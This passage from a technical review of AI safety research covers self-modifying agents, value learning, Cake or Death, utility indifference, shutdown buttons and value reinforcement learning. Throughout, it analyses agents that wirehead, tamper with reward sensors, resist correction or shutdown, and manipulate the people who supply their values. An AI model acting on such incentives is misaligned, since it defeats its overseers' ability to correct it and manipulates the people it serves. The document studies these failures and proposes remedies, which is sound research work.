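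The result holds for any utility function that stays the same, but Hibbard's own design does not quite meet this condition because the agent recalculates its utility function as its model improves. Its present function therefore only approximates what the designers intended. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent might calculate that removing the updates from its own program would best serve this approximation. He calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition.

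### Three ways to value a rewritten future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked how an agent must evaluate the future if it is to leave its goal alone. In their model each action includes a choice of the utility function that the agent will hold at the next step, so the agent holds $u_1$ at first and $u_k$ at step $k$. (In a parallel version, it chooses its next policy directly.) They compare three value functions. At the first step these are

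$$V^{\mathrm{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})\Big],$$

$$V^{\mathrm{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}u_1(h_{1:k})\Big],$$

$$V^{\mathrm{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{re}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}u_1(h_{1:k})\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}$ assumes that the agent's present policy will choose all later actions. In $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{re}}$, each later action comes from the policy the agent will have by then.

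The hedonistic agent maximises $V^{\mathrm{he}}$, which scores each future step with the utility function the agent will hold just afterwards. The ignorant agent maximises $V^{\mathrm{ig}}$. It uses its present utility function but overlooks how modifying itself would affect its behaviour. The realistic agent maximises $V^{\mathrm{re}}$. It also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how it would behave after modifying itself. The ignorant and realistic agents both use current-utility evaluation, which later work on reward tampering applies to reward functions.

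Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to return 1 for every history. Suppose the program has two games left, values a win at 1 and a loss at 0 without discounting, and wins 70% of the games it tries to win. It can send the command during the first game without affecting that game. Afterwards it would consider every move equally good, and we can assume that it would lose the second game.

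| Agent | Value of keeping $u_1$ | Value of resetting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Resets |
| Ignorant | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 | Keeps |

In fact the agent can expect 1.4 wins by keeping $u_1$ and 0.7 by resetting it, and only the realistic agent gets both figures right.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, installing a utility function that returns 1 everywhere is always optimal, because it gives the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The same holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour, so better foresight doesn't help if the agent scores the future with the wrong function. At worst, such an agent would afterwards care only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring its old goal.

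The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, because two policies that differ only in how they change the agent at some step have the same ignorant value. The agent could therefore damage its own circuits by accident. Designers could easily build such an agent by assuming that its actions affect only the outside world.

According to the theorem for the realistic agent, if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, as measured by $u_1$. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so adopting this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and the agent won't adopt it. A successor that it does adopt may still contain bad instructions for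 situations it will never reach.

This improves on Hibbard's result, which relies on the agent keeping its current policy when options tie. He shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but Everitt and colleagues note that this also holds for ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. It also holds without a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its code.

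The theorem shows only that a realistic agent will preserve its utility function. If $u_1$ is the latest reward, the agent will keep that function but may still alter the chess program so that it always sends a reward of 1. Hibbard's design addresses the false input, and realistic evaluation addresses changes to the function, so an agent needs both. Preserving the function also has drawbacks. Like Dewey's agent, a realistic agent resists correction. Everitt and colleagues add that if designers intended $u_1$ to change as the agent learned, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. They also note that it may stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

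### Agents that make mistakes

The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent knows how each modification will change its behaviour and always chooses the best action. It also assumes that the environment doesn't react to the agent's program. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, tested what happens when the agent makes small errors. They keep the 2016 model and start with an agent that doesn't always find the best action, but whose initial choice comes within $\epsilon$ of the highest expected discounted utility. When $\epsilon = 0$, they recover the theorem for realistic agents. Otherwise the expected loss of future utility, measured at step $t$, can be as large as

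$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ reduces the agent's calculated value at the start by only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so a small error in that value can correspond to a very large loss later. For example, a chess agent that could win every game, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, has a total value of 10 at the start. It might install a program that wins the first 66 games and deliberately loses every game from the 67th onwards. This reduces the starting value by only $0.9^{66}\times 10 \approx 0.0096$, which is within the permitted error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\epsilon$, the losses can't begin before game 918.

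Mistaken knowledge causes a loss that doesn't grow with time, because the agent rejects any successor that looks worse by its nearly correct standard. If the agent always chooses the action it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With the same numbers, this is 0.2 out of 10. If its probabilities for what it will observe are wrong by up to 0.01, the loss can reach about 1.65, which is serious.

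These results suggest that the theorem depends more on perfect optimisation than on accurate beliefs about the environment. They don't cover mistaken beliefs about self-modification, because the agents in this model choose their next policy directly. They can be wrong about the world but not about what that policy will be. An agent that couldn't predict the effects of rewriting its code would be closer to the ignorant agent, and Everitt and colleagues left the problem of learning those effects for later research.

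Tětek and colleagues analyse the worst case and don't claim that real agents would decline this quickly. They assume the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that people can't correct it. The agent also never loses more than $\epsilon$ by its own discounted standard, so the decline matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. They expect this mismatch to be common, since designers may add a discount factor only to make planning manageable.

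Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that changes that raise an agent's expected utility can undermine the conditions it needs to learn and generalise later. Corrective feedback may then have little effect. The 2016 theorem doesn't cover this risk because its agent cannot modify how it forms beliefs. An October 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describes the formal results on self-modification as conditional on their assumptions. It leaves open how to evaluate whether an AI system still meets its original requirements after repeated revisions.

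## 2011–2015: learning the utility function, and the incentive to steer what is learned

A realistic agent preserves the utility function it starts with, even if its designers got that function wrong. Dewey's value learner doesn't need the correct function written in advance, but its goal then depends on its observations, which its actions affect. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out when this gives an agent a reason to manipulate the learning process.

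### Dewey's value learner

A value learner has a probability $P(U\mid h)$ for each candidate utility function $U$ after each possible interaction history $h$. It scores a predicted history with every candidate, weights each score by the probability of that candidate given the whole history, and adds the results:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h_{1:m}}P(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<t}\,a)\sum_{U}U(h_{1:m})\,P(U\mid h_{1:m}).$$

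The rule differs from the one for an observation-utility maximiser only in its inner sum. The weights in that sum are the ones the agent would have after seeing all the evidence in the history.

The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the reason with a drone delivering a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can check which before delivering. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. If the drone evaluated future outcomes using its current equal weights, a delivery to either place would be worth 0.5, and checking first would reduce this to 0.4. Under Dewey's rule, checking first is worth $1-0.1=0.9$, compared with 0.5 for a guess, because the drone will then know which delivery counts as correct.

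### One fixed utility function

The inner sum takes a complete history and returns one number, so it is itself a utility function over histories:

$$\bar U(h_{1:m})=\sum_{U}P(U\mid h_{1:m})\,U(h_{1:m}).$$

The designers fix $P(U\mid h)$ for every possible history before the agent starts. As evidence arrives, the agent learns more about which history it is in, but $\bar U$ stays the same. In the words of *Value learners & wireheading*, the scheme "just gives you back a utility function". A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser.

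The protection against rewriting the goal carries over and also covers the learning rule, which is part of $\bar U$. This is a problem if the designers made a mistake in the rule, because uncertainty about the goal doesn't make the agent accept corrections to how it resolves that uncertainty. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction and learn what provides it. Its programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it they are dissatisfied. Instead, the agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

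A history can also score higher under $\bar U$ because of the evidence it contains. Suppose the chess agent doesn't know whether its designers want it to beat a guest or let the guest win, and it takes their answer as final. Its expected score is 0.4, as before, if they say they want it to win, but 1 if they say they want the guest to win, because it can lose on purpose. An agent that can influence the answer therefore has a reason to steer the designers toward saying they want the guest to win, and it can do this without changing $\bar U$ or forging any observation.

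### What the probability axioms guarantee

Dewey considers this risk in a footnote to *Learning What to Value*. He claims that if $P$ obeys the axioms of probability, the agent cannot purposefully shift the probability of any utility function. The relevant law concerns the average of the agent's final beliefs. For an action $a$ at the start,

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\,P(U\mid h)=P(U\mid a),$$

where the sum covers the complete histories that begin with $a$. The agent may end up more or less confident in $U$, but on average it ends up where it was when it had just chosen $a$.

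The law compares beliefs before and after the evidence for a single action, and nothing in the axioms requires $P(U\mid a)$ to equal $P(U\mid b)$ for two different actions. Designers can choose any weights $P(U\mid h)$ that are non-negative and add up to 1 for each history. One legitimate choice makes $U$ correct exactly when a person says it is, however the agent obtained the statement.

A commenter on the 2014 post *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* gives the example of a child who wants a cookie. The child knows that their mother would say it is wrong to take one, but doesn't consider it wrong until she says so, and therefore takes the cookie without asking. The probability that taking it is wrong is 1 if the child asks and 0 otherwise. Each probability equals the average of the child's beliefs after that choice, so the child breaks no axiom.

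Dewey's footnote is correct if $P(U\mid a)$ is the same for every action, as it would be if the correct utility function were a fact that the agent could discover but not affect, but this is an additional assumption about how the designers define correctness. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post *Cake, or death!* made the same mistake as Dewey, concluding that the axioms alone would stop an agent from drifting towards easy goals. Armstrong states the missing condition in the post, where he requires the prior probability of each utility function to be well defined whatever the agent does.

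### Cake or Death

In Armstrong's thought experiment, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. One utility function, $u_c$, gives it 1 for each cake, and the other, $u_d$, gives it 1 for each death. The agent considers the two equally likely to be correct. It can either bake one cake or kill three people, and before acting it can ask its programmer which function is correct.

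Armstrong's decision rule resembles Dewey's, but it scores whole worlds $w$, which can include facts that the agent never observes:

$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{w}P(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u}u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w).$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far and $C(u)$ means that $u$ is correct. In what Armstrong calls the naive version, designers replace $P(C(u)\mid w)$ with $P(C(u)\mid e,a)$, so the agent uses its present weights in every world. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

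This is current-utility evaluation applied to a goal the agent hasn't finished learning. Everitt and Hutter also warn that such an agent tries to avoid learning, because its later self would act on different weights. Dewey's rule doesn't have this problem because it holds $\bar U$ fixed, and $\bar U$ already includes the effect of future evidence on the weights.

Under the correct formula, the agent gives full value to whatever the programmer endorses. Asking therefore has an expected value of $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, so the agent asks. The problem returns if the agent can predict the answer.

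| What the agent expects | Value of asking | Value of not asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer, judged by present weights (naive) | 1 | 1.5 | Doesn't ask |
| Either answer, judged by later weights | 2 | 1.5 | Asks |
| "Cake", when it can make one cake or three deaths (sophisticated) | 1 | 1.5 | Doesn't ask |
| "Cake", when it can make three cakes or one death | 3 | 1.5 | Asks |

In the third row, the agent already knows that the programmer would say "cake", but its weights stay equal until it hears the word, so it can still value three deaths at 1.5. In the last row, it would give up as much as 1.5 to ask and hear the answer. Armstrong notes that this sacrifice could include severe harm to people.

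The agent may also be able to choose whom to ask. In *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, a 2016 post, a hundred people named Harry would say "cake" and one person named Gertrude would say "death". If the agent treats a single answer as decisive, asking a Harry is worth 1 and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so it asks Gertrude. Armstrong lists subtler methods, such as timing a question for when people are tired or wording it ambiguously. An agent could also exploit the trolley problem, in which people tend to judge pulling a lever differently from pushing someone in front of a train, although each action saves more people than it kills. The agent could ask about whichever version gives an example that generalises in the direction it wants.

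### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's first remedy is to require that no action can change the expected probability of any utility function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))\qquad\text{for every } u \text{ and } a.$$

He calls this conservation of expected ethics, and models it on the law that prevents a scientist from designing an experiment expected to favour one hypothesis. It also resembles the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which someone who knows what they will believe later should believe it now. The agent can still learn. When it can't predict the programmer's answer, asking moves the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the average remains 0.5.

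When the agent knows the answer would be "cake", it must already give $u_c$ probability 1. It then bakes a cake whether or not it asks, so asking and not asking are both worth 1. Everitt and Hutter later enforced a version of this condition by restricting the actions their agent could take.

The condition fails when a statement combines facts about value with other facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easier but will find out before it acts. With equal weights on the two, it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for a value of $0.5\times3=1.5$. It also foresees that if it asks a reliable source, it will hear that "the moral value is the hard one". It would then make one of the harder thing, for a value of 1, so it avoids asking.

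Cake and death play the same role in this statement, so both utility functions keep a probability of 0.5 and the condition holds. But the statement changes how value depends on difficulty. If cake turns out to be easy, an agent that asked will give $u_c$ a probability of 0, while an agent that didn't ask will still give it 0.5. Armstrong therefore extends the condition to any fact $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid x,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid x).$$

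An agent that foresees the statement must now accept it without asking. It makes one of the item that is harder to make, and expects a utility of 1, whether or not it asks.

A reader of the 2014 post objected that the agent was only reacting to bad news. Suppose a plan is worth either 0.1 or 1, and someone tells the agent that it is worth 0.1. An ordinary Bayesian agent has no reason to silence them, because the plan would be worth 0.1 anyway. The value learner differs because refusing to listen changes the standard used to evaluate its actions. If it avoids the source, three of the easy thing actually count as 1.5 under its rule.

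The stronger condition also rules out some manipulation that the simpler one permits. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*, a 2016 post, describes a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other. Each answer is equally likely, so the expected probabilities don't change, as conservation requires. In the original Cake or Death problem, a forced answer would still be worth 2 to the agent, compared with 1.5 for acting without one. The agent gains because moving its beliefs to either extreme lets it choose an action that it values fully.

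Let $x$ be the outcome of the robot's random choice. Without the robot, $x$ is no evidence about value, so the stronger condition keeps both probabilities at 0.5 even if the agent builds the robot. The forced answer then has no effect, and the agent gains nothing by building the robot. A contributor to the discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* makes the same point about forced random answers. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a scheme in which a robot infers a person's goals from the person's actions.) The condition also rules out a robot that predicts what people would say and rewires them to say the opposite, because the answer they would have given is also a fact the agent can condition on.

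Armstrong's decision rule and the stronger condition together seemed sufficient to him, but he didn't prove it. In 2014 he had admitted he once felt the same about the simpler condition, so his intuition was probably unreliable. He also had no general method for building an agent that satisfied the stronger condition, and he suspected the condition might be too strict to be useful unless designers limited the facts it covered. Later work gives general definitions of when an agent can influence what it learns to value.

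An agent with no bias towards any answer may still learn too little, or harm people while learning, for example by using a fatal brain scan to read their values accurately. A later post, *Learning desiderata*, separates the desire to learn from unbiased learning and safe learning. It suggests that an AI might meet all three if it is confined to a box and tries to infer what people would have valued if it had never existed.

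### Evidence about values or a definition of them

Some critics thought Armstrong had created the problem by departing from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In the discussion of *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014), one of them proposed that the agent should have beliefs about what people want and treat their statements as evidence. If the agent understands that people's wants cause their statements, it will treat a statement made under pressure as weak evidence of what they want. It would gain nothing by extracting such a statement, because changing what people say does not change what they want.

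Armstrong replied that moral facts are not physical facts. If the rule is that something is bad only when a human says so, an agent could prevent anything from being bad by killing all humans. Designers would prefer a rule about what people would say freely and without manipulation, but then they have to define "freely". The critic answered that they could instead describe one situation free of pressure and let the agent reason from there. Another participant pointed out that it may be hard to tell where an intervention has entered a causal model of a person's mind.

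A similar disagreement arose over what "world" means. In the original Cake or Death problem, a world in which the agent never asks contains no answer. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* preferred to define a world by what would happen under each possible strategy. Such a world includes the answer the programmer would have given if asked, so the agent can't avoid that answer by not asking.

The critics are right that an agent has no incentive to distort its evidence if the correct utility function is a fact it can't affect and its model represents that fact properly. Designers still have to identify that fact within the agent's model, which one participant in the 2014 discussion thought would be possible only for a very advanced AI. With an early system, it would be much easier to specify an input field that programmers fill in, but the agent can affect its contents. Armstrong's second remedy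 was for agents that rely on such a field.

### Making an agent indifferent to a change of values

Armstrong's alternative changes the agent's utility function outright and compensates the agent for the change. In his example, a donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and considers money given to Oxfam a tenth as valuable. If someone else gives the foundation £9, the donor can switch the £10 to Oxfam without losing anything by their own standard, because $9+0.1\times10=10$. An artificial agent can receive this compensation directly in utility.

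Suppose the agent now has the utility function $u$ and its programmers send a signal to replace it with $v$. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it for good. Armstrong writes $u\to v$ if the signal gets through and $u\to u$ if it doesn't. When the change takes place, the agent's overall utility becomes

$$U=v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)+C,$$

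where $C$ contains constants from earlier changes. The agent loses the amount of $v$ it expects to achieve and gains the amount of $u$ it would have achieved had it not changed.

For example, suppose the agent values deaths and can cause three, but its programmers want it to value cakes instead, and it can bake one. If the signal fails, it expects a utility of 3. If the signal gets through, it expects $1-1+3=3$, so it has no reason to block the signal. It also can't gain by persuading the programmers to choose an easier goal. If the new function gave it 100 for doing nothing, the total would be $100-100+3=3$. Once it values cakes, the constants don't affect its choices, so it bakes the cake.

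The subtracted term has to be the expected value of the new function. Armstrong's first draft instead subtracted the amount of $u$ the agent expected to achieve after the change. Under that rule, if $v$ were the same as $u$ but 10 points higher everywhere, the agent's behaviour wouldn't change, but it would receive a bonus of 10 and give up as much as that to get it.

The formula extends a method for shutting an AI down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to detonate explosives if an AI defects. The AI would normally try to seize the detonator first. Armstrong adjusts its utility so that worlds where a chosen random event triggers the explosion have the same expected value as worlds where the event doesn't. Designers can do this without understanding the rest of the utility function, but they have to identify the event in the AI's model. The point from which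 compensation is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that compensates the agent with the value it would expect after reaching the point where people can shut it down. The agent may still take a route that avoids this point.

Armstrong proves that his agent maximises $u$ until the change and $v$ afterwards, without trying to encourage or prevent the change. The agent can still act oddly beforehand. If it can gain 5 units of $u$ now or 6 after the change, it waits, because its compensation depends on what it would have achieved if the signal had failed. After the change it no longer cares about $u$, so it collects neither amount. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use the term "effective disbelief" for behaviour that treats an event as if it could never happen.

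One critic in the 2014 discussion argued that Armstrong might as well give the agent a false belief that the change is almost impossible, since it would act the same way. Armstrong replied that the agent knows the change is likely but can't gain anything by using this knowledge. Avoiding the false belief matters if it would spread to the agent's other reasoning, but the agent still makes bad decisions because it plans for a future that almost certainly won't happen.

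### What the indifferent agent neglects

Before the change, the agent chooses whatever gives the highest $\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$. The new function $v$ doesn't appear in this expression, so the agent ignores how well it can later satisfy $v$. Suppose it could gain 0.01 units of $u$ by burning all the flour it will later need for the cake. Its expected utility after the change would be $0-0+3.01=3.01$, so it burns the flour. Armstrong concedes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this a feature of the design, since indifference requires it, but grants that it may be undesirable.

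The agent also has no motive to preserve the machinery that receives the signal. It would dismantle the receiver if the parts were worth even 0.01 units of $u$. Armstrong also acknowledged this problem, and noted that the agent might build subagents that can't update their values. He thought a small adjustment might solve both problems.

Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent with a shutdown button. Their agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and a function $U_S$ that rewards it for shutting down. After a first action $a_1$, its utility is $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where

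$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The correction makes the expected utility of $a_1$ equal to $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$ whether or not the button is pressed, and $U_S$ cancels out. For example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, however severely $U_S$ penalises machines that keep running.

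This version also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Armstrong's formula removes this incentive because it compares each change with a world in which the same signal fails at random. The coin still shows tails in that world, so the arm adds nothing.

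Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's own version also avoids the problem with the machinery, although the agent would still take bad gambles because it acts as if it had false beliefs. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's concession about subagents. His proof supports the concession because it shows that the agent is indifferent between actions that affect only its future utility function. He had also warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference.

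Even if the machinery survives, the agent will accept any change that arrives through the approved process. Several readers worried about corrupt or mistaken programmers, since the agent would accept a switch from protecting people to making paperclips as readily as any other change. It resists changes made outside the approved process, but the formula doesn't specify what that process should be. Armstrong accepts that a stupid rule for changing the agent's values will produce stupid changes.

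### Learners with limited foresight

Dewey's rule requires the agent to consider every complete history, which no real machine can do. *Value learners & wireheading* examines what happens when designers approximate the rule. Suppose an agent plans only five steps ahead and can modify itself. At the next step, its horizon would normally extend one step further, and it might give up something within the original five steps to gain something after them. The agent doesn't yet care about that later gain, so it would prefer that its successor plan only four steps ahead, then three, and so on. A commenter compares the agent to someone who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due after that. This person would also want to stop their future self from spending the third year worrying about repayment.

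The post calls such approximations "sticky" because a value learner that has adopted one would see any improvement to it as an unwanted change of values. It then protects the approximation instead of the goal its designers intended.

Approximation can also bring back the incentive to manipulate. The post describes an AI that looks through images of handwritten digits and flags the nines. A neural network scores each decision from −1 to 1, and the designers retrain the network at every step on examples marked by people. If the AI chooses the decision that scores highest now, it can't plan ahead, so it can't plan to influence the people. If it looks ahead and judges its actions by the network it expects to have later, it can get a higher score by changing how people mark the examples.

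The post suggests testing such designs by imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains and asking whether pressing it would raise the AI's expected utility. The digit-flagging AI fails if it can make people approve every flag, because the later network would then give it the maximum score whatever it flagged. An exact value learner passes only if its $P(U\mid h)$ gives no weight to approval obtained by pressing the button.

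The proposed remedy is to predict changes to the utility function with a separate model that leaves out any influence the agent's actions have on the people who supply the evidence. The model doesn't have to be accurate. The agent would still want to learn, for example by playing practice rounds that don't count towards its score, but the button would no longer appear to help. This is, in the post's words, "a sort of weird doublethink". The agent could also change people's judgements by accident, and its plans would not account for the damage.

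## 2016: value reinforcement learning

Armstrong's conditions describe agents that gain nothing by steering what they learn, but he had no general method for building one. In July 2016, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in New York, Everitt and Hutter presented a concrete design called value reinforcement learning. Their agent receives an ordinary reward signal but treats each reward as evidence about the true utility function. It can choose only actions that pass a test on its own beliefs.

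### Reward as evidence

The agent makes one decision and receives one reward. Its action $a$ leads to a state $s$, which includes the condition of its reward sensor. The principal, here a chess judge, emits the inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent doesn't know $u^*$ and sees only the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r),$$

where $d_s$ is the delusion function of the state. If the sensor works, $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the judge emitted.

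The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ covers what will happen: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state, given the condition of the sensor. $C$ covers what the principal wants, and starts with a prior weight $C(u)$ for each candidate utility function. A candidate predicts exactly one reward in each state, so $C(r\mid s,u)$ is 1 if $u(s)=r$ and 0 otherwise. The average over all candidates is

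$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_u C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u),$$

which is the total weight of the candidates that value the state at $r$. After observing a reward, the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

$$C(u\mid s,r)=\begin{cases}C(u)/C(r\mid s)&\text{if }u(s)=r,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Value reinforcement learning uses Bayes' rule to discard every candidate utility function that disagrees with the reward and scale up the weights of the rest. Designers only need to supply the prior, whereas Dewey's value learner required them to specify how likely each utility function is given each possible history.

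The two sets of beliefs can disagree about the same state because $B$ predicts the sensor's reading and $C$ predicts what the judge would award. Suppose there are three possible rewards and a chess agent has no idea which positions count as wins. It may then have $C(1\mid s)=1/3$ for every position, but if its sensor is stuck at 1, $B(1\mid s)=1$. Everitt and Hutter base their test on this difference.

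### The unconstrained agent is a reward maximiser

Without the test, the agent chooses the action with the highest value

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

Like Dewey's value learner, it judges each outcome by the beliefs it would have after seeing the evidence. But in this scheme the evidence and the utility are the same number. After the agent observes $r$ in state $s$, only candidates with $u(s)=r$ have any weight left, and their weights add up to 1. The innermost sum is therefore

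$$\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)=r,$$

and the value of the action becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,r = V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a).$$

This is the reward maximiser's rule. Treating reward as evidence doesn't protect the agent at all if it can choose the evidence.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent chooses between a neutral position and a loss, and can set its sensor however it likes. The possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The agent considers two utility functions, of which $u_1$ is correct.

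| Candidate | Prior weight | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ gives a loss the value 1, so its weight afterwards would be

$$C(u_2\mid \text{loss},1)=\frac{\tfrac13\times1}{\tfrac23\times0+\tfrac13\times1}=1.$$

The agent would be certain that it was supposed to lose and would value losing at 1, while staying neutral with a working sensor is worth 0. It therefore loses on purpose and falsifies the evidence, even though it starts out thinking that the judge probably wants it to avoid losing.

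The proof that this agent equals a reward maximiser has a gap, because it requires every reward the agent might observe to fit at least one candidate, and the chess example doesn't meet this condition. If the agent stays neutral and fixes its sensor at 1, neither candidate fits the reading, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Everitt and Hutter value the neutral position at 0 whatever the sensor does, but a reward maximiser would value this action at 1. A third candidate that assigned 1 to the neutral position would remove the conflict, however small its weight. The unconstrained agent would still wirehead, but it would then be indifferent between staying neutral and losing, as long as the sensor read 1.

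### Consistency-preserving actions

The test relies on an assumption about states in which the sensor works. In such states, the two sets of beliefs must predict the same rewards:

$$d_s(\check r)=\check r\ \text{ for all }\check r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\ \text{ for all } r.$$

Everitt and Hutter then call an action consistency-preserving if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r \text{ and every state } s \text{ with } B(s\mid a)>0.$$

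The constrained agent calculates the same value $V(a)$ as before but chooses only among these actions. Under the consistency assumption, an action that can't lead to a deluded state always passes. An action that fixes the sensor at 1 usually fails, because the agent is sure the sensor will read 1 but not sure the judge would award 1.

Ideally, designers would forbid delusion directly, but they would have to find the sensor's condition in the agent's representation of the world, which they may be unable to read. The test only requires the agent to report two probabilities. Designers also don't have to foresee which sequence of limb movements might interfere with the sensor, because the agent's predictions reveal this.

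### Why the constraint removes the incentive

Take a consistency-preserving action and any state $s$ that it might lead to. The agent's expected belief in a candidate $u$, averaged over the rewards it might observe there, is $\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$. Because the action passed the test, $C(r\mid s)$ can replace $B(r\mid s)$, which gives

$$\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)=C(u).$$

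The first equality is Bayes' rule. The second holds because each candidate's probabilities for the possible rewards add up to 1. The division by zero can't arise here, since any reward with a positive probability under $B$ also has a positive probability under $C$.

The result is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. Putting it into the value of the action gives

$$\begin{aligned}
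V(a)&=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u u(s)\left(\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\right)\\
&=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The reward no longer appears. Among the permitted actions, the agent's preferences depend only on the states they lead to, judged by its present beliefs about utility. Everitt and Hutter conclude that it avoids wireheading in the same sense as a utility agent. (A candidate utility function can still value the sensor reading itself, and the theorem doesn't exclude this.)

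The agent can still learn, as under Armstrong's condition. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. A self-deluding action is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

Both the constrained and unconstrained agents maximise expected reward, but the constrained agent has fewer options. Its safety therefore depends entirely on which options the test removes.

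Designers could instead build an agent that maximises the final expression directly, without a test. Everitt and Hutter reject this for agents that make many decisions. If $C(u)$ stayed fixed, the agent would never learn. If designers updated $C(u)$ after every reward, the agent would try to avoid learning, like the naive agent in Cake or Death.

### Checking the chess example

The table applies the test to the chess example, assuming that the agent expects the judge's awards to follow $C$ and knows how each sensor setting affects them.

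| Action | Observed reward | Passes | $V(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, sensor works | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, sensor works | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | No | 1 |
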